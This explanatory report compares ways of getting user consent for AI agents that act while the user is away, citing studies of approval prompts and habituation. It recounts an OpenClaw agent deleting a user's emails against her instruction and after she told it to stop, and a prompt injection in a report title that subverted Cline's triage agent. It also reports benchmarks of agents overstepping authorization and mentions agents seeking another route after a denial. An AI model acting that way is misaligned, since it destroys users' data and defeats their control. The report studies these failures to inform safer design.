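# Consent for AI agents that act while the user is away: per-action confirmation, per-app opt-in and standing grants compared

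## What it means to consent to an agent's actions in advance

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send, buy, delete and read as well as write. Agents can now work for hours, or on a schedule, while the user is away and cannot approve each action when the agent requests it. There are three main ways to arrange permission for such work. With per-action confirmation, the agent pauses before an action until the user allows or denies it, from a phone if necessary. With per-app opt-in, the user gives the agent access to a whole application, website or connected service. With a standing grant, the user permits a class of actions in advance, ideally with limits on scope, amount and time.

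*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a language model with other software. The model only produces text, and the other software carries out the actions. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request, known as a tool call, the software runs the requested operation, such as deleting a certain email, and returns the result to the model. A connector lets the agent use an outside service, such as a mailbox, through the user's own account.

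Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) explains that the agent's host application gets a list of tools from a server and calls them as the task requires. The relevant tools can change mid-task, and no central authority checks that a tool's name and description cover everything the tool does. The protocol leaves permission decisions to the host application. According to *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), this choice leads to a mismatch between what the user wants at the moment and the authority the agent ends up with.

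A model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, which leaves agents open to prompt injection, where an agent mistakes text in a web page, email or file for an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a case from January 2026. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up an agent to sort user reports, and an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a software package. After exploiting further flaws, the attacker got the package into an official update, and thousands of computers ended up with a different agent, OpenClaw, without their owners' consent.

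### The inbox deletion of February 2026

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can act without waiting for a prompt. In late February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment and safety at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running it on a Mac mini and asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces. The agent began deleting emails anyway. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes a message in which the agent said it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue ordered it to stop, but it kept deleting. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes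 by hand.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a speaker at the Mobile World Congress who exaggerated the incident, saying that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The agent's own message to Yue afterwards said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation was that the agent had lost her instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the software replaces earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Her request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left the instruction out. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the instruction was only in the chat, which compaction rewrites,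 and that a rule in the agent's permanent memory file would have survived. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered that it did and had violated it. This seems to contradict her account, but the answer is poor evidence of what the context held during the deletions, because her question had just repeated the instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation experimentally in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, tools to list, read and delete emails, and instructed it to suggest deletions but not make them until told to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the software compacted it into a summary, and the agent then received a scripted message such as "continue". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards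 it deleted emails without approval in 30. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions, and it had lost the constraint in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. Yue's explanation is therefore at least plausible, although the test covers a single model.

The researchers also tested repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, about one in eight.

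The loss is more likely in long jobs. In one set of agent sessions, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of such constraints at 10,000 tokens, and fewer as sessions grew longer. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build, so an agent can keep pursuing a goal after losing the limits on how to reach it.

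Yan concludes that a plain-language instruction is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A connector that could read mail but not delete it would have kept Yue's messages in place, no matter what the summary left out.

### Instruction, consent, permission and guess

In everyday use, "permission" can mean any of four things, which differed in the case of Yue's inbox. The instruction is what she typed. Her consent is what she agreed to, which was that the agent could read and propose, and could act once she had approved. The technical permission is what the software let the agent do, which went well beyond her consent because the mailbox connection accepted delete commands. The fourth is the agent's working guess at what she wanted, which after compaction seems to have been a clean inbox.

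Ideally, an agent's technical permissions match what the user has consented to. Some systems don't enforce this. Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents includes a category for designs with no known enforcement, which rely on the agent's best efforts to comply. Even an enforced rule may not match a user's consent. Their example is a product-wide rule that keeps passport details from every website except recognised airlines. The rule blocks a customer who wants to give the details to a specialist travel service, and it still lets airlines have the details of a customer who wants to share them with nobody.

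*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents overstep when the software lets them. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overreach, meaning actions that go beyond the task the user assigned. For each task, they specified the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions lie outside the assignment. They left the forbidden actions technically possible, reasoning that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. They ran four models on the tasks, each at two reasoning levels and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent did something outside its authorization in 19.2% of them.

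More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate of overreach (19.3% at the low setting, 19.1% at the high one). Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overreach than malicious text did (23.5% against 17.6%), so keeping attackers out would not solve the problem. The tasks derive from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the overall rate does not measure how often agents overreach in daily use. It does show that a model's interpretation of an instruction does not reliably keep its actions within limits.

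The agent's guess about what the user wants causes the most trouble in theory, because every agent has to make one. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates expressed intent (the request as the user stated it), inferred intent (the software's interpretation of it) and authorized intent (the part of that interpretation that the rules in force permit). *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper about robots, raises the hard case of whether a person has consented when a machine infers their goal and acts on it unasked.

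The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, suggests that inferring a user's consent is not enough. In the American Law Institute's definition, which Zhang and colleagues adopt, the relationship arises when the principal "manifests assent", and assent that someone else only infers has not been manifested. But delegation loses its point if the user must spell everything out. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) mention designs in which the agent learns what the user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path. They add that where to set the threshold for asking is still an open question.

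It is reasonable to let an agent guess the details of something the user agreed to, such as reading the calendar in order to reschedule a meeting, but not to let a guess replace the agreement. To follow this rule, software has to turn a loose request into limits it can check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this one of the hardest problems in the field, because someone must also verify that the limits match what the user meant, and few users will read policy code.

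### An overnight task and the parts of a grant

A short request can leave a lot unsaid. Suppose that at ten in the evening an airline cancels a traveller's flight for the next morning. The traveller has a meeting in the destination city at two the next afternoon, tells an assistant "get me there in time for the meeting", and goes to bed. The assistant can use the traveller's email, calendar, travel-site account and payment card. It has to read the cancellation notice, check the calendar, search for seats, choose one, enter the passenger's details and pay. It might also write to the people at the meeting.

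*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a similar request, "Handle my travel", sets no spending limit, names no acceptable airports, and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket and who may see identity documents. It proposes defining the agent's authority in a form that software can enforce, with named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and rules for renewal and approval. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a kind of contract that specifies who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes. A recorded permission of this sort is a grant, and its scope is the set of actions and resources it covers.

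| Part of a grant | What it settles | What the traveller's message leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants | Whose authority the agent uses | Whether an employer who pays for the card has a say |
| Which agent | Who may act, and whether it may pass work on | Whether another company's booking agent may take over |
| Which action | The permitted operations | Whether to buy a ticket or only reserve a seat |
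| Which resource | The accounts, data and money within reach | Which card, and whether passport details may go to a new site |
| Conditions | Limits on price, purpose and circumstances | The highest fare, the airports, refundable or not |
| Duration | When the permission ends | Whether it lapses with the booking or in the morning |
| Revocation | How the user withdraws it | How to stop a purchase that is under way |

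### What absence changes

A user at the keyboard can clarify a vague grant by answering questions. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, because agents may have asked more often in tasks that were easier to get right. The simulated user in those tests also replied whenever an agent made contact, whereas an assistant acting for a sleeping traveller must wait, give up or decide alone.

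An absent user also cannot interrupt the agent. Yue was awake and saw the deletions as they happened, but she still had to reach the machine to stop them. The owner of an agent that runs overnight usually learns what it did afterwards. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a user's account of OpenClaw, describes handing over tasks at midnight and finding a message the next morning about what the agent had done, where it was stuck and what it needed. Jenkins and colleagues argue that human oversight requires both the power to intervene and enough knowledge to intervene sensibly. A morning report gives the user some of that knowledge, but only after the chance to intervene has passed.

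Circumstances may also change after the user agrees. Fares can rise overnight, and the host may email at midnight to postpone the meeting. The agent may act later than planned. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks for its Cowork agent in February 2026, a task that came due while the computer was asleep ran only once it woke (Willison, 2026). Even a failed attempt can disclose personal information. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares the user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to the next, leaving the first restaurant with the address. The traveller's passport number could spread across travel sites in the same way.

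### The conditions for valid consent

Theories of consent usually require it to be informed, specific, voluntary and revocable, and data protection law sets similar conditions. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers software that acts inside a user's accounts, applies most of these conditions to agents. The user should know which agent is getting authority, which data it will see, how long access lasts, which actions it may take and which need separate confirmation. Permission for one task should not carry over to another.

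The user's absence most directly strains the requirement that consent be informed. The traveller can know in advance that the assistant may spend up to a certain sum, but not which ticket it will buy or what it will find in the mailbox. The user can be informed only about the limits on what the assistant may do, so the quality of the consent depends on how well those limits are set.

Advance consent is also hard to make specific, for a related reason. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that a user cannot list every permission an agent may need before a task begins, because there are too many possible actions and they depend too much on context. A very narrow grant will therefore stop the assistant the first time something unexpected happens, while a broad one covers purchases the traveller did not foresee.

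Being away can make a user's advance consent less voluntary, even when the user decides without pressure, because it narrows the alternatives. Jenkins and colleagues, following an established definition, describe coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often force a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place and gives the user little insight or control. A user who will be asleep cannot answer the prompts. That falls short of coercion, but it makes a click on "allow" weaker evidence of what the user would have chosen with more options.

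In *Delegation Rights*, revocation means that the user can end the agent's authority without closing the account, and that doing so cancels active credentials and stops pending automated actions. To revoke, the user must notice a reason to withdraw and be able to reach the controls. The traveller can do neither while asleep from ten in the evening until the alarm goes off, so only limits already in the grant, such as an expiry time or a spending cap, can stop the assistant during those hours.

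## Confirming each action, and what happens when nobody answers

With per-action confirmation, the user does not have to foresee everything before leaving, and can judge a particular ticket at its actual price instead of a class of purchases. But someone has to answer each request, and the traveller cannot do that while asleep.

### The life of a permission request

Suppose the assistant has found a flight seat and is about to buy it. The model produces a tool call that specifies the operation, flight, passenger, fare and card. The host application holds the call and checks it against a set of rules.

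The check usually has three possible results. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes network rules for the company's coding agent, Codex, that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Other products ask according to the type of action. Claude's Google Drive connector asks by default before it shares, moves or trashes a file, according to support text in Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*.

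ChatGPT may deny a sensitive action without showing the user a prompt, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Codex runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. The sandbox limits what the agent can touch, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox's limits still apply when nobody is there to answer.

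If the rules require a person's approval, the application shows a description of the proposed action with buttons to allow or deny it. If the user allows the action, the application lets it proceed. If the user denies it, the agent has to continue without it.

A denial can be ambiguous. A traveller who rejects a €900 ticket may want a cheaper one or may have decided not to fly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are rejecting a single action or a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent may respond to "deny" by looking for another way to do the same thing.

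### How long an answer lasts and what a prompt must show

Most prompts also let the user choose how long the answer lasts. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' guidance for interface designers, sets out three durations. "Allow this time" covers one call. "Allow for this chat" covers every later call to the same tool or command in that conversation, and "Always allow" covers all conversations. A user who picks either of the longer options has issued a standing grant mid-task, often without having planned to.

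These longer permissions apply to the tool, not to the details of each call. A user who allows a payment tool for the rest of the chat has also approved the next purchase, whatever its price, unless another rule sets a limit. Cloudscape omits the choice of duration for one-off decisions, such as releasing new software, because there is no later call to cover. Buying a replacement flight is also a one-off decision.

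Some products limit what the user can permanently allow. Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, lets the user permanently allow actions on a website, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* it still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. ChatGPT does not offer "Always allow" for actions that need an additional safety review, or to members of employer-managed workspaces.

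An answer is meaningful only if the user can tell what the action will do. Cloudscape recommends showing the tool's name, a short explanation of what it does, and the full text of any command. Designers should also explain whether the user can reverse the change and what happens if it goes wrong. For some irreversible actions, the user must also type a confirmation. Designers should not preselect "approve" for a risky operation, because pressing Enter by accident could then confirm it.

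The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied based their decisions on similar information, namely the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. For the flight, a useful prompt would give the total fare, the airports and times, the refund terms, the card, and the company that would receive the passport details. A prompt that reads only "Allow book_flight?" gives none of this. Even a complete prompt is little help if the user approves it out of habit or never sees it at all.

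### What silence can mean

When nobody answers, the software still has to handle the request, and its five main options would leave the traveller in very different positions by morning.

| Default | What the traveller finds in the morning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A request to buy a seat that may be gone | An approval given late may apply to an offer that has changed |
| Time out and deny | No ticket, and perhaps a list of alternatives | The time limit may be much shorter than the night |
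| Skip the step | The other work done, but no ticket | Later steps may assume that the skipped one succeeded |
| End the run | No ticket, and work stopped partway | Harmless work stops too |
| Proceed | A ticket | The user never agreed to that purchase |

Proceeding without an answer defeats the purpose of asking. Silence from a sleeping person is not the manifest assent that agency law requires. If the traveller wants the assistant to buy a ticket without an answer, that permission belongs in a standing grant with a price limit, and the software should not infer it from an unanswered prompt.

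The other four options respect the user's authority, but they can still cause harm. The traveller may miss the meeting, and an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a folder may leave files in two places. Skipping an action is especially a problem when later actions depend on it. For example, an assistant that skips the purchase might still email the host to confirm an arrival time.

Cloudscape recommends cancelling an unanswered request and reporting what did not happen, with a message such as "This request expired. Nothing was deployed." This is a sensible default for actions with serious consequences. Waiting can also work if the user approves a call hours after the agent proposed it, provided the software checks the details again before running it. Otherwise the traveller could wake at six, approve the fare on the screen, and pay a different one.

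### What current products do with unattended runs

Products differ in what they do when nobody answers, and the same product may do more than one thing. Claude Cowork's scheduled tasks normally run remotely, so they no longer need the user's computer to be awake. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, if a task needs a connector tool that the user has set to "Always ask", it may wait for an answer or finish without it. Those outcomes are quite different if the user needs a ticket, and the user has to plan for both.

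OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a task pauses until the user reviews any action that requires approval, which may include sending a message or changing data in another service. Users can receive task notifications by push message or email, and can check for pending approvals on the page that lists their scheduled tasks. OpenAI suggests looking there if an event-triggered task stops responding, since it may be waiting for approval.

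According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex automations run without asking for approval, under a policy called "never", whenever the user's organisation allows it. The sandbox mode then determines which actions succeed. In read-only mode, a call that needs to change a file or use the network fails. In a mode that permits changes within the project folder, calls that reach beyond the folder fail unless the user has made an exception. With full access, the agent can change files, run commands and use the network.

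Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, and Anthropic lists them as having no permission prompts. The user decides what a task can access when setting it up. A new task includes all of the user's connectors unless the user removes some, so a user who accepts the defaults may give a code-review task access to an unrelated mailbox.

Mistral's assistant normally asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or modifying a file. For scheduled tasks, Mistral's *Schedule tasks* tells users to pre-authorise the relevant actions by setting them to "Always allow" for the connector. It also advises them to use unattended runs for reading and summarising, and to review any prompt that sends or changes something before pre-authorising it. This is good advice, but a user who wants an unattended task to send an email still has to give up confirmation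 for that action.

Google's Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before it sends communications, modifies data, makes purchases or submits web forms, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. If a website asks the user to sign in while Spark is working in a remote browser, the task stops until the user takes over. But Google warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. In one of Google's examples, a schedule responds to a delayed flight by notifying the user and proposing a new itinerary. A traveller who was asleep would have no new seat until they approved the itinerary in the morning.

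### Approval from a distance

A user who is away may still be able to approve actions by phone. The simplest way is through a notification that opens the agent's request. Messaging apps can also be used for approval. Anthropic's *Personal connectors* describes Claude asking for approval in a Slack channel before it starts using someone's own connectors for a task.

Sometimes the agent needs permission from an outside service, which has to check for itself that the user agrees. An existing standard covers this case. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a process, usually shortened to CIBA, that separates two devices. The user deals with a service on the consumption device, and proves their identity and gives consent on the authentication device. The requesting software contacts the identity provider directly,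 without sending the user through a web browser, so the user does not need to be at the computer where the request starts. For an agent, the process would work as follows:

1. The agent's software sends the identity provider's server a request that identifies the user and names the access it wants. It can add a short message and a preferred expiry time.
2. The server authenticates the software and checks the request. It verifies, for example, that the request identifies a known user, as Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow* explains.
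3. The server replies at once with an identifier for the request and the time before it expires. In a sample reply in Ping Identity's *PingFederate Server*, the request lasts 120 seconds and the software may check for an answer every three seconds.
4. The server contacts the user, typically by opening an app on their phone, according to Connect2id.
5. The software keeps checking. Until the user answers, it receives a reply such as "authorization_pending", which appears in documentation from Authrim. Alternatively, as cidaas' *Initiate CIBA Authentication* describes, the server can notify the software when it is time to collect the result.
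6. If the user approves, the software receives a token, a digital credential that it can use to get the access it asked for. If the time runs out first, the request lapses.

The short expiry works poorly overnight. In Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, requests last 120 seconds by default and 300 at most. Even at the maximum, covering an eight-hour night would take 96 consecutive requests. Under CIBA, an unanswered request therefore counts as a refusal within minutes, which is safe but useful only if the user is awake and near the phone.

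Another weakness is that the user may see very little. PingOne limits the message to eight characters, and Curity's sample request uses "2X56". According to IBM's documentation, the message appears on both devices to link them. A person at a computer can compare the code on the screen with the one on the phone. The traveller in bed has only the phone, so they have nothing to compare the code with, and the code contains no flight or fare details.

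A confirmation request can give the user more context. ConnectID's security profile for requests that share identity details requires a readable statement of purpose (ConnectID, 2026). IBM accepts a structured list of detailed permissions with the request, and this list could in principle specify a flight and a maximum price. The phone app would have to display those details, and the travel service would have to enforce them. Otherwise the traveller approves access to an account and the agent still decides what to buy.

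### How often a run finishes without the user

Even infrequent prompts can stop most long runs. Suppose a task has n actions and each one independently needs approval with probability p. The run then finishes without needing the user with probability (1 − p)^n. For 18 actions and a 5% chance of a prompt at each, this is 0.95^18, or about 40%. These runs average only 0.9 prompts each, but about 60% of them need an answer at some point.

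| Number of actions | 1% need approval | 5% need approval | 10% need approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 18 | 83% | 40% | 15% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

For 90% of the 18-action runs to finish unattended, no more than about 0.6% of actions, or roughly one in 170, could need approval. Remote approval raises the completion rate if the user answers. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of needing approval (p = 5%). If the user has an independent 50% chance of approving each request in time, an 18-action run finishes 63% of the time. If the user is asleep and answers none, it finishes 40% of the time.

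The independence assumption is unrealistic because prompts probably cluster in difficult tasks. If they do, more runs would finish without a prompt than the formula predicts for the same average rate. Some actions also need approval every time. If purchases are among them, the traveller's task can never finish unattended, however rarely the other steps need approval. The formula counts only runs that need no answer. A product that skips unanswered steps could complete more runs, although with parts missing.

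### Approving a plan or a checkpoint

Approving a plan before the agent starts can reduce the number of prompts. In its manual mode, Claude in Chrome proposes a list of websites and an approach, which the user can accept or send back for changes. According to Anthropic, it then works independently within the plan but asks before departing from it or taking certain sensitive actions. It does not make purchases under any setting, so the traveller would have to make any purchase personally. Google's Gemini Agent also shows a plan first. According to *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, the user can confirm or decline each task in the plan, or tap "Confirm all".

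Plan approval suits absent users because they decide before leaving. If it lowered the share of actions that need separate approval from 5% to 1%, the agent's chance of finishing an 18-action run unattended would rise from 40% to 83%. But a plan made at 10 p.m. probably can't specify which flight will be available at midnight, and if the agent has to deviate from the plan, it still has to ask the user.

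The agent can also ask at chosen checkpoints during the task. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied where to put these checkpoints in *When Should Users Check?* They first watched eight people use three commercial or open agents on five tasks. Seven of the eight disliked checking the work only at the end, and one said that if they had to check every step, it would be easier to do the job themselves. When something went wrong, participants usually confirmed that the result was bad, went back through the history to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for it to redo the rest.

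The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. If the user has verified the work up to step i, the expected time to finish with the next check at step j is:

T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo time + T*(m − 1)]

Here T*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k, and the sum covers every step m after i, up to and including j. Checking more often adds confirmation time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake. The program works backwards from the last step to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected time. In one example with five actions of varying reliability, once the user has verified the first action, the program places checks after the second, third and fifth.

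Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent on online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checkpoints from the model and once with a check only at the end. Both versions had the same kind of error at the same point. The model's checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them.

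The benefit depended on where the error was. Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, made little difference when the mistake came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. All of these paired runs contained an error. In a run without one, checkpoints would only add time, so the saving should shrink as agents become more reliable. The researchers assumed that the agent would get each step right between 87.5% and 93% of the time, based on agents available in 2025. At 90% per step, a ten-step task succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

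The experiment is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can be better than a single check at the end when the user is there to answer every request, as its participants were. The main study did not compare checkpoints with step-by-step confirmation. If each answer took hours to arrive, a model that only minimises time would place fewer checkpoints, possibly only the one at the end. With only that one, the traveller would check the ticket after the assistant had bought it.

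Minimising time is the wrong goal when the agent cannot redo the action. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future models include factors such as money and risk, and that high-stakes actions have mandatory checkpoints however accurate the agent seems. An assistant could do all the reversible work first: read the notice, check the calendar, compare flights, and reserve a seat if the airline offers a free hold. It would then need only one answer before paying. If the traveller slept through the request, the assistant would have a shortlist ready in the morning, and perhaps a seat still on hold.

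## Why habitual approval fails

A confirmation prompt protects users only if they consider the request before approving it, and often they don't. One reason is habituation, in which users pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. Users also approve requests they have read but not understood, and some reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer wording won't help users who have stopped reading, and showing fewer prompts won't help users who can't interpret the ones that remain.

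### How repetition reduces attention

Most experiments on habituation have used security warnings, such as a browser's alert about a dangerous website. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a mental model of a warning and compares later warnings with it. If a new warning looks similar, the person relies on the model and examines the warning itself less closely, without deciding to ignore it.

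Habituation to warnings starts early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed habituation for longer. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner once a day for five days and looked at images of warnings and ordinary software while a camera tracked their eyes. Each warning appeared four times a day. On average, participants' eyes came to rest at 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. The researchers also showed new images each day, which let them separate habituation from general tiredness.

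The second experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The store listed each app's requested permissions before installation. The researchers told participants to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. Participants saw about five permission warnings a day. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end.

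That average combines two groups. Among participants whose warnings always looked the same, the rejection rate fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only to 76%.

Each exposure made very little difference by itself. For the unchanging warning, and leaving aside a temporary improvement after a day's break, the researchers' statistical model is:

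log-odds of rejecting a risky app = 2.082 − 0.027 × (warnings seen so far)

This gives an 89% chance of rejection at the start. After 71 warnings, the average number over the three weeks, it falls to about 54%. A coding agent could show that many prompts in a day or two, although people may habituate differently when they arrive faster.

Participants who installed a risky app suffered no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that participants who saw changing warnings were also unharmed, yet kept rejecting most risky apps. This is a good argument that habituation played a part, though false alarms may also have contributed. Users of agents probably experience both, because most actions they approve turn out fine.

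### Approval without understanding, and approval by choice

People heed some browser warnings much more often than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about insecure connections, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70.2% of Chrome's. WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers' two possible explanations, that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was bothering them with invalid ones. A high approval rate for permission prompts is ambiguous in the same way, because a user may have good or bad reasons for approving nearly all of them.

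A user who reads every prompt may still not know what they are approving. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the reports. The prompts showed the command the agent wanted to run, but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the script.

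Other users understand the risk and accept it. Checking a request is worth the trouble only if

p × c × L > t

where p is the chance that the request is dangerous, c is the chance that checking would reveal this, L is the loss it would prevent, and t is the cost of checking. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a check takes 30 seconds and never fails. The user then spends about 8.3 hours checking for each dangerous request found. If a typical mistake takes an hour to repair, the user saves time by approving everything unread. If it would wipe out a year of unsaved work, checking is well worth it. A policy of not checking can therefore make sense for the average request and still be disastrous for a rare one. It can also make sense for the user but not for a customer or employer who bears the loss.

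*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. It found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, as do 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. This was most common for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36% of respondents) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

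Ignorance of the danger doesn't seem to explain habitual approval. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, an adjustment that matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the results suggest that warning users about the risks will not make them review actions more carefully.

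### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that the high approval rate suggests many users approve prompts without reviewing them.

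An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviews requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the rest, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who clicked "allow" every time without reading the prompts would have a rate of 100%. An approval rate of 97% means 300 refusals, which could include all the dangerous requests or hardly any.

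| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 300 at random | 0.3 on average | 299.7 on average | 97% |
| Refuses every dangerous request, and 290 others as unhelpful | 10 | 290 | 97% |

The comparison with plans is more informative, because it shows that users are willing to reject what an agent proposes. But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas few people have an opinion on whether the agent should list the files in a folder. Approval rates could differ this much even if users read plans and requests for single actions with equal care.

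To measure how well people review requests, a researcher has to know which ones are dangerous, and the simplest way is to plant some.

### The planted-command study

For a study of permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command.

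Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. These figures imply the rest of the table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
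| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the reviewer and the testers, 943 would have been blocked, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than with the reviewer alone. The testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so they did little to make up for its mistakes.

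The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. However, Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Habituation within the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on. Some may have arrived already used to such prompts, and others may not have recognised the danger or may have cared little about the outcome. Participants in Vance and colleagues' app store experiment rejected 87% of risky apps at first, but they had a list of four things to refuse and had passed a quiz on it, while the testers had no such list. Knowing what to look for may matter at least as much as not yet being used to the prompts.

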